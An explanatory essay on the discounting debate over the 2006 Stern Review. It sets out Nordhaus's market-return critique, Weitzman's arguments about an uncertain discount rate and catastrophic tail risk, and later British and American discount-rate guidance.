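# Nordhaus's and Weitzman's 2007 reviews of the Stern Review: discounting and catastrophe

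## What the Stern Review claimed and how discounting works

The Stern Review is a report on the economics of climate change that the British government published in late 2006. Nicholas Stern, the economist who led it, concluded that the world should begin deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions at once because the damage avoided would far outweigh the cost. Most economists who had modelled the problem favoured a slower start. Much of the argument that followed concerned the discount rate, the yearly rate at which an economist marks down future goods or money against present ones. The choice of rate hardly matters over a year or two, but over a century it can determine whether a policy's benefits exceed its costs.

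### Stern's findings

Gordon Brown, then Britain's finance minister, commissioned the work in July 2005, and it appeared on 30 October 2006, according to Dialogue Earth's *A Stern warning on global warming*. Stern came from the middle of the profession. He had been chief economist of the World Bank and a senior official at the Treasury, and Ackerman (2007), in *Debating Climate Economics*, remarks that nothing in this background pointed to a radical report. (Ackerman was writing for the campaign group Friends of the Earth, and mostly takes Stern's side.)

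The Stern Review projected that, without new policies, greenhouse gases could reach double their pre-industrial concentration as early as 2035. That would make more than 2°C of warming almost certain, with a more than 50% chance of eventually exceeding 5°C. To estimate the economic damage, Stern's team used PAGE, a computer model that combines a simple simulation of the climate with one of the world economy. Their main estimate was a loss equal to at least 5% of consumption "now and forever", and perhaps 20%.

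Climate damage starts small and grows over generations, so the Stern Review expressed it as the permanent cut in consumption, beginning today, that would reduce welfare by the same amount. The 5% is therefore an average over time and over possible outcomes, not a forecast for any particular year. How much the distant years count in that average already depends on the discount rate.

The range from 5% to 20% reflects what the team chose to count. The lower figure covers only market losses. Adding rough values for health and the environment raises it to 11%, and assuming a climate more sensitive to carbon dioxide raises it to more than 14%. The last step, to 20%, gives extra weight to losses in poor countries, where most of the harm will fall. Ackerman describes this step as speculation on Stern's part. Stern compared these losses with the cost of abatement, about 1% of GDP a year.

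For that price he proposed to hold greenhouse gases near 550 parts per million, counting each gas as the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect. The level was about 430 at the time, and about 280 before the Industrial Revolution. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, calculated that emissions would have to fall by about 3% every year, starting almost immediately. Expected warming would then be about 2°C after a century and level off near 3°C.

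Most modellers recommended what economists call a climate-policy ramp, with modest cuts now that tighten steadily over later decades. By Weitzman's figures, concentrations on that path pass 600 parts per million within a century. Expected warming reaches 2.5°C by then and later rises well above 3°C. After a hundred years, expected warming under the ramp and under Stern's policy differs by only about half a degree. Most of the benefit of Stern's extra effort comes later, which is one reason the discount rate matters so much.

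The ramp results from discounting, because if future costs count for less than present ones, it makes sense to delay them. In an efficient plan, the implicit price on carbon rises at roughly the rate of interest, so it doubles about every twelve years at 6% and about every fifty at 1.4%. Stern's low rate therefore makes the price start higher and rise much more slowly than it would at a high rate.

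Stern's team disliked having the whole report judged by its model. Replying to critics in *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* (2007), Simon Dietz and colleagues wrote that the case rested first on a detailed account of physical impacts, such as changes in sea level, the water cycle and extreme weather. They said economic modelling over centuries was inevitably "grossly simplistic". They may well be right about the models, but nobody can show that benefits exceed costs without adding up the damages. Weitzman complained that Stern used a model but refused to commit to it, or to any other framework in which outsiders could test his advice.

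### Goods and welfare

Discounting converts future values into present ones. Someone who borrows £100 at 3% interest owes £103 a year later, so £103 next year has a present value of £100. All the rates here are net of inflation. The effect compounds, so at 3%, £100 due in a century is worth about £5 today.

A planner can discount future goods while caring equally about people in every century. If people a century from now are richer, an extra £100 will do less for them than for people today, so the planner will give it less weight. Discounting welfare, by contrast, means counting the same happiness or suffering for less simply because it comes later. The yearly rate at which someone does this is the rate of pure time preference, δ (delta).

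Dasgupta (2006), a Cambridge economist and an early critic of Stern, treated these as two separate ethical questions. The first is how to trade our own well-being against that of future generations, given that they come later. Its answer is a value for δ. The second is how to trade off well-being between people regardless of when they live. Its answer is a value for the consumption elasticity, η (eta), which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. At η = 0, an extra pound counts the same whoever receives it. At η = 1, it is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, so a 1% rise in income has the same value for everyone. At η = 2, it is worth a quarter as much to that person. Economists use the same number for aversion to risk, since a gamble also shifts consumption between better-off and worse-off situations.

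The two come together in a formula named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate on goods and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. If consumption grows at rate g, then after t years it is exp(gt) times today's level, and an extra unit of it adds only exp(−ηgt) times as much welfare as it would today. Discounting welfare itself at rate δ multiplies this by exp(−δt). The product is exp(−(δ + ηg)t), which is the discount factor for the rate r = δ + ηg. If consumption per person doesn't grow, r equals δ. If it falls fast enough, r is negative, and £100 of benefit to our poorer descendants is worth more than £100 now.

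Stern used δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and g = 1.3%, which gives r = 1.4%. Weitzman used δ = 2%, η = 2 and g = 2%, which gives r = 6%. He called these values a "trio of twos" and offered them as a rough guess at what most economists would consider reasonable. The rate in the *Green Book*, the British Treasury's guidance for appraising public projects, was between the two. The last two columns of the table show how each rate, held constant, discounts a loss a hundred years away.

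| | δ | η | g | r | Value today of £100 lost in a century | Benefit-cost ratio in Weitzman's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | £24.70 | 4.5 |
| *Green Book* | 1.5% | 1 | 2% | 3.5% | £3.00 | 1.1 |
| Weitzman's "trio of twos" | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | £0.25 | 0.1 |

δ is the parameter with the most obvious moral content, but on these figures it accounts for only 1.9 of the 4.6 percentage points between Stern's 1.4% and Weitzman's 6%. The other 2.7 come from η and g. Weitzman noted that δ = 0 with η = 3 also gives 6%.

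By Ackerman's account, Dasgupta agreed with Stern that δ should be close to zero but wanted η between 2 and 4. With Stern's other values, that puts r between 2.7% and 5.3%. As long as incomes keep growing, the present generation is poorer than later ones, so a stronger dislike of inequality leads to doing less for the future. Stern replied that anyone who believes in so high an η should also call for very radical redistribution from rich to poor today. The challenge is fair, but it is better evidence that few people live by such values than that the values are wrong.

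### Weitzman's two-period example

To show how much the discount rate matters, Weitzman reduced the problem to two dates, the present and a century later. A loss of $1 trillion at the later date has a present value of about $247 billion at a rate of 1.4%, but only about $2.5 billion, a hundredth as much, at 6%. Choosing between the two rates therefore has the same effect as a hundredfold disagreement about the damage from warming.

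He then asked whether it is worth giving up 1% of GDP now to avoid losing 5% of GDP in a century. The ratio of benefit to cost is

5·exp(100(g − r))

The 5 is the ratio of 5% to 1%. The formula includes growth, g, because the later 5% is a share of a larger economy, and r because the benefit has to be discounted back to the present. On Stern's values, g − r is −0.1% and the ratio is 4.5, so the benefit far exceeds the cost. On the trio of twos, g − r is −4% and the ratio falls to about 0.1, which puts the benefit far below the cost.

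The Ramsey equation gives r − g = (η − 1)g + δ, which shows why Stern's result is so strong. When η is exactly 1, the growth term vanishes, whatever the growth rate. Descendants who are ten times richer lose ten times as many pounds when they lose 5% of GDP, but each pound matters a tenth as much to them. Only δ remains, which Stern had set close to zero, and Weitzman thought this was "stacking the deck".

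By the same formula, the investment is worthwhile as long as r exceeds g by less than about 1.6 percentage points. If δ is raised to 1.5% and Stern's other values are unchanged, the ratio falls to 1.1. If η is raised to 2 instead, the ratio is 1.2. With both changes, it falls to 0.3. Stern's conclusion therefore holds narrowly if he accepts either of his critics' changes, but fails if he accepts both.

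The tests that Stern's team ran with the full model fit the first half of this. Ackerman reports that the central estimate of damage fell from 10.9% of consumption to 3.3% with δ at 1.5%, and to 3.4% with η at 2. Either change cuts the estimate by more than two thirds but leaves it well above the 1% cost of abatement. Ackerman takes this as support for Stern. Weitzman thought the sensitivity analysis that Stern had added to the original report showed nearly the opposite of robustness. Both readings are defensible, because abatement is still worth its cost in either case, but by a much smaller margin.

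Weitzman admitted that the example is crude, and its inputs are open to question in both directions. He thought the true cost was at least twice the assumed 1% of GDP, which would be enough for costs to exceed benefits in the borderline cases above, though not in Stern's own. He also noted that other economists usually estimate damages a century from now at 0 to 3% of GDP. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out everything after the first hundred years, even though temperatures on the ramp are still rising at that point.

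### Why Stern chose 0.1%

Stern chose a near-zero δ on moral grounds. He held that people's welfare should not count for less because they are born later. His only reason for discounting future welfare was that a natural or man-made disaster could wipe out humanity, so he weighted each future year's welfare by the probability that anyone will be alive then.

Stern put the risk of human extinction at 0.1% a year. His δ accounts only for this risk, so his pure time preference is, strictly speaking, zero. Compounded over a century, the risk comes to almost one in ten, a figure that writers on existential risk later quoted as an estimate in its own right. Ackerman calls the 0.1% arbitrary. The precise figure mattered little for Stern's purposes, because setting δ to zero would change the ratio in Weitzman's example from 4.5 to 5.

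Higher values of δ have consequences that many people would find hard to accept. Stern pointed out that at 1.5%, the lives of grandchildren living fifty years after you count for about half as much as yours. At the 2% in Weitzman's trio, a person living a century from now counts for about a seventh. Many economists answer that δ should come from how people actually save and invest, not from a philosophical principle. Weitzman called Stern's approach "paternalistic", and William Nordhaus based much of his criticism on a similar objection.

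Nordhaus, of Yale, and Weitzman, of Harvard, reviewed Stern in separate articles in the September 2007 issue of the *Journal of Economic Literature*. Nordhaus had spent years developing DICE, one of the first models to combine the economy and the climate. In the early 1990s, he had already argued that the 1.5% discount rate the economist William Cline used to call for strong action was too low. He now argued that Stern's call for immediate deep cuts depended on a near-zero δ. Weitzman agreed that Stern's discount rate was too low, but thought that a small and poorly known chance of catastrophe might justify strong action anyway.

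## Nordhaus's case against a near-zero discount rate

Nordhaus agreed with Stern that the world should put a price on carbon and cut emissions. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, a draft dated less than three weeks after Stern's report appeared, Nordhaus (2006) called the report's results "fundamentally correct in sign if not in size". He objected to the speed of the cuts, which he attributed to Stern's discounting. He argued that with the discount rates that governments, businesses and other climate modellers used, Stern's dramatic results would disappear and the climate-policy ramp, with modest cuts at first and steeper ones later, would return. In his 2007 review, he supported this with an argument about capital markets, three runs of his own model and a thought experiment.

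### The return on capital

Money spent on cutting emissions could instead go into factories, schools, medical research or better low-carbon technology. Nordhaus put the real return on capital at about 6% a year. At that rate, $100 invested today grows to about $40,000 in a century. A climate project that earns Stern's 1.4% turns the same $100 into about $400 of avoided damage. On this reasoning, people a century from now would be better off if we made the 6% investment and left them the proceeds. This argument leads to the ramp, in which the world invests first where returns are highest and shifts towards emission cuts as it grows richer.

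In *Right for the Right Reasons*, the Stern team's final reply in the journal *World Economics*, Dietz, Anderson and colleagues (2007) objected that no market shows what one generation owes to people born a century later. Existing markets give conflicting rates. Fifty-year inflation-linked British government bonds were paying about 0.5%, while some private investments returned 15% or 20%. These returns also leave out any environmental damage the investments cause.

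Their other objection concerned method. A discount rate is meant for judging small changes around a growth path that the analyst takes as given. Severe warming could change the path itself, and if it left people poorer, the right discount rate would be lower. They therefore wanted to compare total welfare on each path, without fixing a rate in advance.

These replies show that a market return cannot determine how much we owe to later generations, but the opportunity cost remains. If another investment earns 6% for a century and later generations receive the proceeds, the climate project leaves them worse off, however much we owe them. But the generations in between may spend the money first.

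Money also may not be able to replace what warming destroys. Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson, two economists outside Stern's team, used this point to make a strong case for early cuts in *An Even Sterner Review* (2008). As incomes grow and nature deteriorates, people will pay more and more for what remains. If the price of environmental goods rises by 4% a year relative to other goods, a planner who discounts at 5.5% in effect discounts environmental losses at only 1.5%. An environmental loss a century away that would cost £100 at today's prices then has a present value of about £22, instead of 41p.

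In *Why Economic Analysis Supports Strong Action on Climate Change*, Dietz and Stern (2008) say Sterner and Persson showed that this effect can justify strong and urgent cuts even at a higher discount rate. The result depends on the share of environmental goods in human welfare, how much warming damages them, and how easily manufactured goods can replace them. Dietz and Stern welcomed the argument but thought it might describe an extreme case. The argument is still a better answer to Nordhaus than an appeal to fairness, because someone can accept his discount rate and still dispute what the invested money could buy.

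### Matching returns and savings

The Ramsey equation, r = δ + ηg, relates the return on capital (r) and the growth rate (g), which economists can observe, to δ and η, which express value judgments. An analyst who wants the equation to match the observed figures can choose δ or η, but not both. Nordhaus objected that Stern had chosen both and so described an economy unlike the real one. With growth at 2%, Stern's choices would give a return of only 2.1%, far below Nordhaus's 6%.

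A society that cared so much about its descendants would also save more for them. How much more depends on the model. In the simplest one, where output is proportional to capital and there is no technical progress, the ideal savings rate is (r − δ)/(ηr), or 98% of output with a 6% return and Stern's values. Dasgupta and Nordhaus both argued that Stern's choices implied implausibly high saving.

Dietz and colleagues replied, correctly, that the result changes once technical progress contributes to growth. In an economy with a stable population, where technology drives growth of 2% and capital earns 30% of income, the ideal net savings rate is 0.3g/r. Stern's values give about 29% of output, which is high but not absurd, while a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2 give about 11%. This answers the objection about savings but not the one about returns, because the return on capital under Stern's values is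 still 2.1%.

Nordhaus also denied that ethics requires Stern's formula, which adds up the welfare of all generations. Each generation could instead aim to leave at least as much total capital as it inherited, including nature, technology and skills, and many discount rates are compatible with that aim. A follower of the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst off, might maximise the well-being of the poorest generation. If growth continues, that generation is ours, so on this view we should consume more now. A more cautious planner would try to protect consumption on the riskiest path, perhaps by stockpiling vaccines, grain, oil and water.

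Nordhaus did not choose among these views. His list shows that concern for future people can take several forms, but it gives no moral reason to set δ at 1.5%. Dietz and colleagues wrote that they had not heard a serious ethical argument for a δ of 2% or 3%.

### Three runs of DICE

Nordhaus then tested the values in DICE-2007, the latest version of his model. DICE finds the path of investment and emission cuts that maximizes discounted welfare, and calculates the carbon price needed to produce those cuts. The first run used his own values and the second used Stern's. The third kept Stern's δ but raised η to 3, which brings the return on capital back to market levels. The returns in the table come from the Ramsey equation with steady growth of 2%, whereas growth in the model varies over time.

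| Run | δ | η | Return on capital | Carbon price in 2015, per ton of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's values | 1.5% | 2 | 5.5% | $35 |
| Stern's values | 0.1% | 1 | 2.1% | $360 |
| Stern's δ with a higher η | 0.1% | 3 | 6.1% | $36 |

(A ton of carbon makes 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide, so $35 is about $9.50 per ton of carbon dioxide, and $360 is about $98.)

The carbon price follows the return on capital, which depends on δ and η together, so a near-zero δ does not by itself produce a high price. Stern's values raise the price tenfold, but the third run has the same δ and its price is within a dollar of Nordhaus's own. With growth at 2%, people a century from now are about seven times richer than we are, and at η = 3 an extra dollar is worth about 400 times less to them. Even a planner who values their welfare as much as ours will therefore refuse to make large sacrifices on their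 behalf.

This is the most damaging part of Nordhaus's review, because it lets someone accept Stern's moral principle and still reject his policy. It also qualifies Nordhaus's own claim that everything depends on the near-zero δ, since Stern's result also requires a low η.

To defend the result, Stern's team therefore had to rely on its argument that a high η implies radical redistribution. Dietz and colleagues calculated that if A has five times B's income and η = 2, taking a dollar from A to help B is an improvement even if 96% of it is lost in the transfer. At η = 3, the permissible loss is more than 99%. Few people today judge redistribution that way, and the team thought values between 1 and 1.5 more credible. But Nordhaus chose 3 to match observed returns, not to express a view of fairness.

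The team also used Stern's model to separate the effect of the ethical values from the effect of risk. The table shows the estimated cost of unchecked warming as a permanent loss of consumption.

| | Best guesses only | Full range of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 1.5%, η = 2 | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| δ = 0.1%, η = 1 | 3.5% | 10.9% |

Dietz and colleagues concluded that ethics and risk both matter, and that critics were wrong to attribute the high estimate to ethics alone. They were right, but the figures support Nordhaus more than they acknowledged. With his values, counting the full range of outcomes adds only half a percentage point to the estimated damage, which barely exceeds the 1% cost of abatement.

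The choice of η hardly matters if damage rises more steeply with temperature, because the outcomes are then so bad. When the team made damage grow with the cube of warming, the estimated loss was 33% at η = 1 and 29% at η = 2.

### The wrinkle experiment

Nordhaus also applied near-zero discounting to a simpler case, in which scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate system that will permanently reduce consumption by 0.1% starting in 2200. With Stern's values, it would be worth giving up as much as 56% of one year's world consumption today to remove it.

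Because η is 1, growth cancels out, as it did in Weitzman's two-period example, and only δ remains. Measured in years of present consumption, the loss is

∫₂₀₀^∞ 0.001·exp(−0.001t) dt = exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.82

Nordhaus gives the figure as 81.8%. At a δ of 0.1%, the whole future counts as much as 1,000 undiscounted years, so losing 0.1% of consumption every year adds up to one year's consumption. Delaying the loss by two centuries reduces that total by only 18%.

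The 81.8% figure is based on linear utility, where each dollar given up today lowers utility by the same amount. With η = 1, utility is logarithmic, so the loss of utility grows faster than the amount given up. Giving up a share x of this year's consumption lowers utility by −ln(1 − x). Setting that equal to 0.818 gives x = 1 − exp(−0.818), or 56%.

In his 2006 draft, Nordhaus used a loss of only 0.01% and found that it justified paying 15% of a year's consumption, about $7 trillion. He called this "completely absurd". The formula above gives about 8% for a loss that small, which is still several trillion dollars.

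Nordhaus's values also give an odd result. With δ at 1.5%, η at 2 and growth at 2%, removing the 0.1% wrinkle is worth about 0.0026% of a year's consumption, or a little over $1 billion, even though the loss would be about $2.6 trillion a year by 2200 and would keep growing. Refusing to pay $2 billion to prevent that loss is easier to defend given that the victims would be about 55 times richer than we are, and that $1.2 billion invested at 5.5% would grow to more than $70 trillion by then. However, no investment may be able to earn 5.5% for two centuries. Both this result and the earlier one come from extending a constant rate much further than anyone has evidence for.

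In the "hair trigger" version, the wrinkle has only a 10% chance of appearing. The expected loss is a tenth as large, but preventing it is still worth about 8% of a year's consumption. Slight evidence of a remote danger can trigger an enormous response now. Nordhaus warned that the same reasoning could lead countries into preventive wars over speculative technologies in the distant future. A planner with a low δ would also have to count the war's lasting harm, so the reasoning doesn't necessarily favour fighting, but the decision would rest on guesses about events centuries away.

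Nordhaus found that Stern's headline figures also depend on remote events, with more than half of the estimated damage falling after 2800. In the Stern Review's scenario with high climate sensitivity, according to the 2006 draft, losses average around 5% of output over the first two centuries and reach 13.8% in 2200. If they stay at that level, a rough calculation with Stern's parameter values puts about 7% of the total before 2200 and 51% after 2800.

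Stern's team repeated that its case did not rest mainly on modelling, which took up only one of the 13 chapters in the first half of the report. Dietz and colleagues compared such models to those of free trade. They argued that most economists support free trade because of case studies and basic theory, and put less faith in modelled estimates of its gains. For climate policy, the team asked whether it was worth paying a premium of about 1% of GDP to reduce the physical risks. It said critics who would let greenhouse gases rise to 650 parts per million should say so openly. Dietz and Stern cited estimates that this level gave a 25% to 53% chance of warming eventually exceeding 5°C.

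The challenge is fair, since we can see that 5°C of warming would be dangerous without projecting damage to the year 2800. But the worst of the danger comes late, and Stern's team itself wrote that we would be motivated to protect future generations from it only if we gave them significant ethical weight. We still have to choose that weight, even if we set the model aside.

### Discount rates in 2025–26

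Expert opinion has moved to a discount rate closer to Stern's than to the 6% in Nordhaus's review. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, found strong support among philosophers for a real rate of 2%, which most economists also back. The sample included only 29 philosophers with expertise in discounting, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*. Despite the agreement on a rate, differences remain over how to bring the ethics of future welfare into policy.

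Nordhaus's rate has fallen as well. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe DICE-2023, in which the return on climate investment starts at 4.5% and declines over time. They add half of a 5% risk premium to a risk-free return of 2%, because they assume a "climate beta" of 0.5. The beta measures how much the payoff from climate investment rises and falls with the rest of the economy. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that the evidence for their beta is thin.

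On the model's best path, the social cost of carbon in 2020 is $50 per ton of carbon dioxide. That is about $183 per ton of carbon, five times the 2015 price in the 2007 review, though inflation and higher damage estimates explain part of the rise. The social cost still depends heavily on the discount rate. It is $32 per ton of carbon dioxide at a constant 5%, $87 at 3%, $176 at 2% and $485 at 1%. On the best path under the standard assumptions, warming reaches 2.6°C by 2100. At a constant 2%, the rate favoured in the surveys, Barrage and Nordhaus find that limiting warming to 2°C passes the cost-benefit test.

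American guidance has gone the other way. The 2003 version of the White House budget office's Circular A-4 prescribes rates of both 3% and 7% for regulations. The think tank American Action Forum explains that the 3% rate represents society's time preference and the 7% rate the average pre-tax return on private capital. At 7%, $100 of benefit in a century is worth nine cents today. The Biden administration replaced both rates with 2% in 2023, according to the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The budget office rescinded that version in February 2025 and reinstated the old one, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. In April it also restored the 1992 guidance for federal programmes, through the Office of Management and Budget's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025).

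In Britain, HM Treasury based its discount rate on the return to private capital until 2003, when it switched to time preference. The February 2026 edition of its *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets the rate at 3.5% for short-term proposals. The rate falls to 3% after 30 years and to 2.5% after 75, so distant costs and benefits are discounted less than they would be at a constant 3.5%.

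Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study for the Treasury, recommended a discount rate that starts at 3%. They combined a δ of 0.5%, an η of 1.25 and growth of 1.5%, then subtracted 0.5 percentage points for the risk of rare economic disasters. This gave 1.875%, close to the yield of about 2% on inflation-linked government bonds, and they chose 2% as the risk-free rate. They added one percentage point for the risk of ordinary projects. They started from welfare, as Stern did, and checked the answer against the market, as Nordhaus wanted. The Treasury's formal response appears alongside the study in *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (HM Treasury, 2026).

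Freeman and Groom start from the same risk-free rate of 2% as Barrage and Nordhaus, but adjust it differently for risk. They would lower the rate to 1.5% for projects that pay off most when the economy does badly, such as preparing for pandemics, though they do not name climate policy as an example. Nordhaus's higher rate is appropriate if cutting emissions brings its largest benefits in a rich, fast-growing world with more to lose, but the rate should be below 2% if the main value of cutting emissions is to prevent a disaster that would leave people much poorer.

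## Weitzman's case that catastrophe may matter more than discounting

Weitzman thought Stern's discount rate was too low, but he also doubted that anyone knew the right one. In his 2007 review, he argued that this uncertainty justifies a lower rate over long periods. He then suggested that the rate may matter less than a small chance of disaster.

### An uncertain discount rate

Weitzman pointed out that an economist unsure which discount rate is correct should average the discount factors rather than the rates. Suppose Stern's 1.4% and his critics' 6% are equally likely to be correct. A payment of £100 in a century is worth £24.70 today at 1.4% and 25p at 6%. The average is about £12.50, which corresponds to a single rate of about 2%. At 3.7%, the average of the two rates, the payment would be worth only £2.50.

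If each rate rᵢ has probability pᵢ, the effective rate over t years is

r(t) = −(1/t)·ln Σ pᵢ·exp(−rᵢt)

With even odds on 1.4% and 6%, the effective discount rate is 3.4% over ten years, 2.6% over fifty and 2.1% over a hundred. It keeps falling towards 1.4% over longer periods because compounding at 6% leaves almost none of the value. Even a 10% chance that Stern is right lowers the rate for a century from 6% to 3.6%.

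The result depends on averaging present values. If we instead average what £1 invested today would grow to in a century, the same odds give a rate of 5.3%. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, attributed the low long-run rate to risk aversion. Returns are low in bad futures, when extra money is worth more. That is a good reason for a low rate if we are uncertain how productive the economy will be, but it is less convincing here because much of the gap between 1.4% and 6% comes from disagreement about δ and η, which are partly ethical choices.

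Market returns also differ widely. By Weitzman's figures, shares had returned about 7% a year and short-term US government debt about 1%. The right rate for a climate project depends on its beta, which measures how closely its returns follow the economy. Most climate models, including Stern's, treat damage as a percentage of output. Under that assumption, cutting emissions brings the largest benefits when the world is rich, so the beta is 1 and the right rate is about 7%. In the 1990s Nordhaus had argued against using the risk-free rate, and in his 2007 review he used a 6% return, which likewise assumes that climate investments carry ordinary market risk.

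Weitzman replied that economists had adopted the percentage formula for convenience. Warming does most of its harm to "outdoor" things such as farming, coasts and natural landscapes, and those losses have little to do with progress in computing or medicine. Supposing that only half the payoff follows the economy, he discounted that half at 7% and the other half at 1%. Over a century, this is equivalent to discounting the whole payoff at about 1.7%, close to Stern's rate.

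Weitzman did not defend his choice of one half for beta, and the discount rate depends as much on the averaging method as on beta. Barrage and Nordhaus used the same beta in 2024, with a safe return of 2% and a risky return of 7%, but they averaged the rates and got 4.5%. Weitzman's formula averages the discount factors instead, which gives 2.7% over a century for the same returns.

Weitzman also found a problem with Nordhaus's requirement that δ and η match market returns. When growth is uncertain, with standard deviation σ, the Ramsey equation gives a safe return of δ + ηg − ½η²σ² and a premium on shares of ησ². If δ, g and σ are all 2% and η is 2, the safe return should be 5.9% and the premium 0.1%, but the observed figures were about 1% and 6%. Matching both observed figures would require a δ of 151% a year and an η of 150, which nobody believes. Nordhaus's values match the average return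 on capital only because he leaves the safe return out of the comparison.

Investors may accept low returns on safe assets as insurance against disasters too rare to appear in the historical record. Weitzman thought the fear of such disasters might also be central to climate economics.

### Why rare disasters can dominate

Weitzman averaged the six main scenarios in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. He got a mean warming of 2.8°C over the coming century, with a standard deviation of about 1.6°C. He took this to imply roughly a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C and a 3% chance of more than 6°C. The 3% is his own rough inference. A normal distribution would give 2.3%, but he assumed a somewhat thicker upper tail.

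The Earth has not been that warm for tens of millions of years. Discounting assumes that other investments can compensate our descendants for climate damage. If warming is mild, they often can, by paying for air conditioning or sea walls. Weitzman could not imagine what investment would make up for a transformed biosphere. He therefore wanted to treat emission cuts as insurance against ruin, whereas Nordhaus's ramp treats them as a way of spreading consumption over time.

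The insurance is hard to price because we can learn little from experience about how likely rare events are. A disaster with a one-in-1,000 chance each year has a 90% chance of not occurring in a given century. If the yearly chance is one in 10,000, the chance of a century without it is 99%. Such a century therefore hardly helps us tell the two risks apart, although one is ten times the other.

Weitzman showed what this ignorance can do to a cost-benefit calculation. When consumption grows by g, an extra unit is worth exp(−ηg) as much as a unit today, leaving δ aside. If g follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected value of a sure extra unit is

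E[exp(−ηg)] = exp(−ημ + ½η²σ²)

With μ and σ at 2% and η at 2, this comes to 0.96.

Now suppose we must estimate μ and σ from n past observations. Even if the estimates are also 2%, we have to allow for the chance that the true spread is larger. Our beliefs about g then follow a Student-t distribution, which looks much like a normal distribution but has fatter tails. This change alone makes the expected value infinite.

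Far out in the tail, the probability density of a fall of size x (that is, g = −x) shrinks roughly as 1/xⁿ, while the value of an extra unit to people who have suffered that fall grows as exp(ηx). An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the product exp(ηx)/xⁿ rises without limit, and the average is infinite. More data make the probability shrink faster, but the average remains infinite for any finite n. The tail of a normal distribution shrinks as exp(−x²/2σ²), which is fast enough to keep the average finite.

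The infinity comes from outcomes in which consumption almost vanishes. At η = 2, the product starts to rise at x = n/2, which corresponds to consumption below 1% of today's level with ten observations and less than a ten-billionth of it with fifty. Nobody would be alive in such a world to value the extra unit, so the infinite figure can't be a literal guide to spending.

Weitzman argued that his analysis put the burden of proof on anyone who ignored the small chance of catastrophe, but his practical advice was moderate. He wanted governments to tighten emissions limits gradually while paying for research into early signs of runaway warming. He also wanted them to plan for emergencies, including how they might cool the planet with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. If the evidence turned out badly, they could "declare all-out war" on emissions in ten or twenty years.

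This advice depends on getting a warning in time, and Weitzman admitted that the warning might come too late. He ended by leaving to history whether Stern was more right than wrong and, if so, whether he was right "for the right reasons" or "for the wrong reasons". The title of the Stern team's paper, *Right for the Right Reasons*, indicates that they did not consider the question open.

### The dismal theorem

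In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved a general version of the result and called it the dismal theorem. He avoided an infinite result by setting a floor below which consumption cannot fall. The floor depends on λ, the rate at which people would give up consumption to reduce the risk of a civilization-ending catastrophe. A λ of 100 means they would give up about 1% of a year's consumption to remove a one-in-10,000 risk. People value their own lives at roughly this rate, and Weitzman thought the rate for civilization must be much higher.

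At η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption. By the theorem, as λ rises without limit, the expected value of a sure unit of future consumption also rises without limit, however much data we have. The table applies such floors to the 2007 example, with μ and σ again estimated at 2%.

| λ | Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Expected value with 3 observations | Expected value with 50 observations |
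|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.1 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5.9 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | about 270 | 0.96 |
| No limit | None | Infinite | Infinite |

When we know very little, the answer depends almost entirely on λ, which nobody can measure. With fifty observations, λ makes no practical difference over the same range. The theorem covers both cases, so concluding that climate policy should depend on the tail also requires a judgment about how little we know. Weitzman argued that we know very little about the effect of adding greenhouse gases this fast, since nothing comparable appears in the geological record.

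Weitzman calculated that if λ is 1,000 and η is 2, people would give up 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. With λ at 100, the same formula gives about 33%.

Weitzman's temperature estimates were also much more alarming than in 2007. He started from 22 studies of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Averaging their upper tails gave about a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. He then estimated that, if only gradual cuts are made, there is a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C.

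Those studies mostly left out carbon that warming itself would release, for example from thawing permafrost. Weitzman included it using the formula S = 1.2/(1 − f), where S is climate sensitivity and f measures the strength of feedbacks. One study suggested adding 0.067 to f. This raises a sensitivity of 3°C only to 3.6°C, but it raises 7°C to 11.5°C and 10°C to 22.6°C. Small errors in f therefore have a much larger effect at the top of the range. Weitzman called his final probabilities "wildly uncertain", which is consistent with his argument but makes the figures a poor basis for policy.

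### Nordhaus's objections

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He made this case in more detail in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

Nordhaus began with an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. In the utility function Weitzman used, with η above 1, utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. This implies that the world should pay the $10 trillion even if the chance of impact were 10⁻²⁰ or far smaller. Nordhaus thought it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad. The example is a good reason to reject the infinity in the 2007 review. It is a weaker objection to the 2009 version, where any finite λ makes such a tiny risk negligible.

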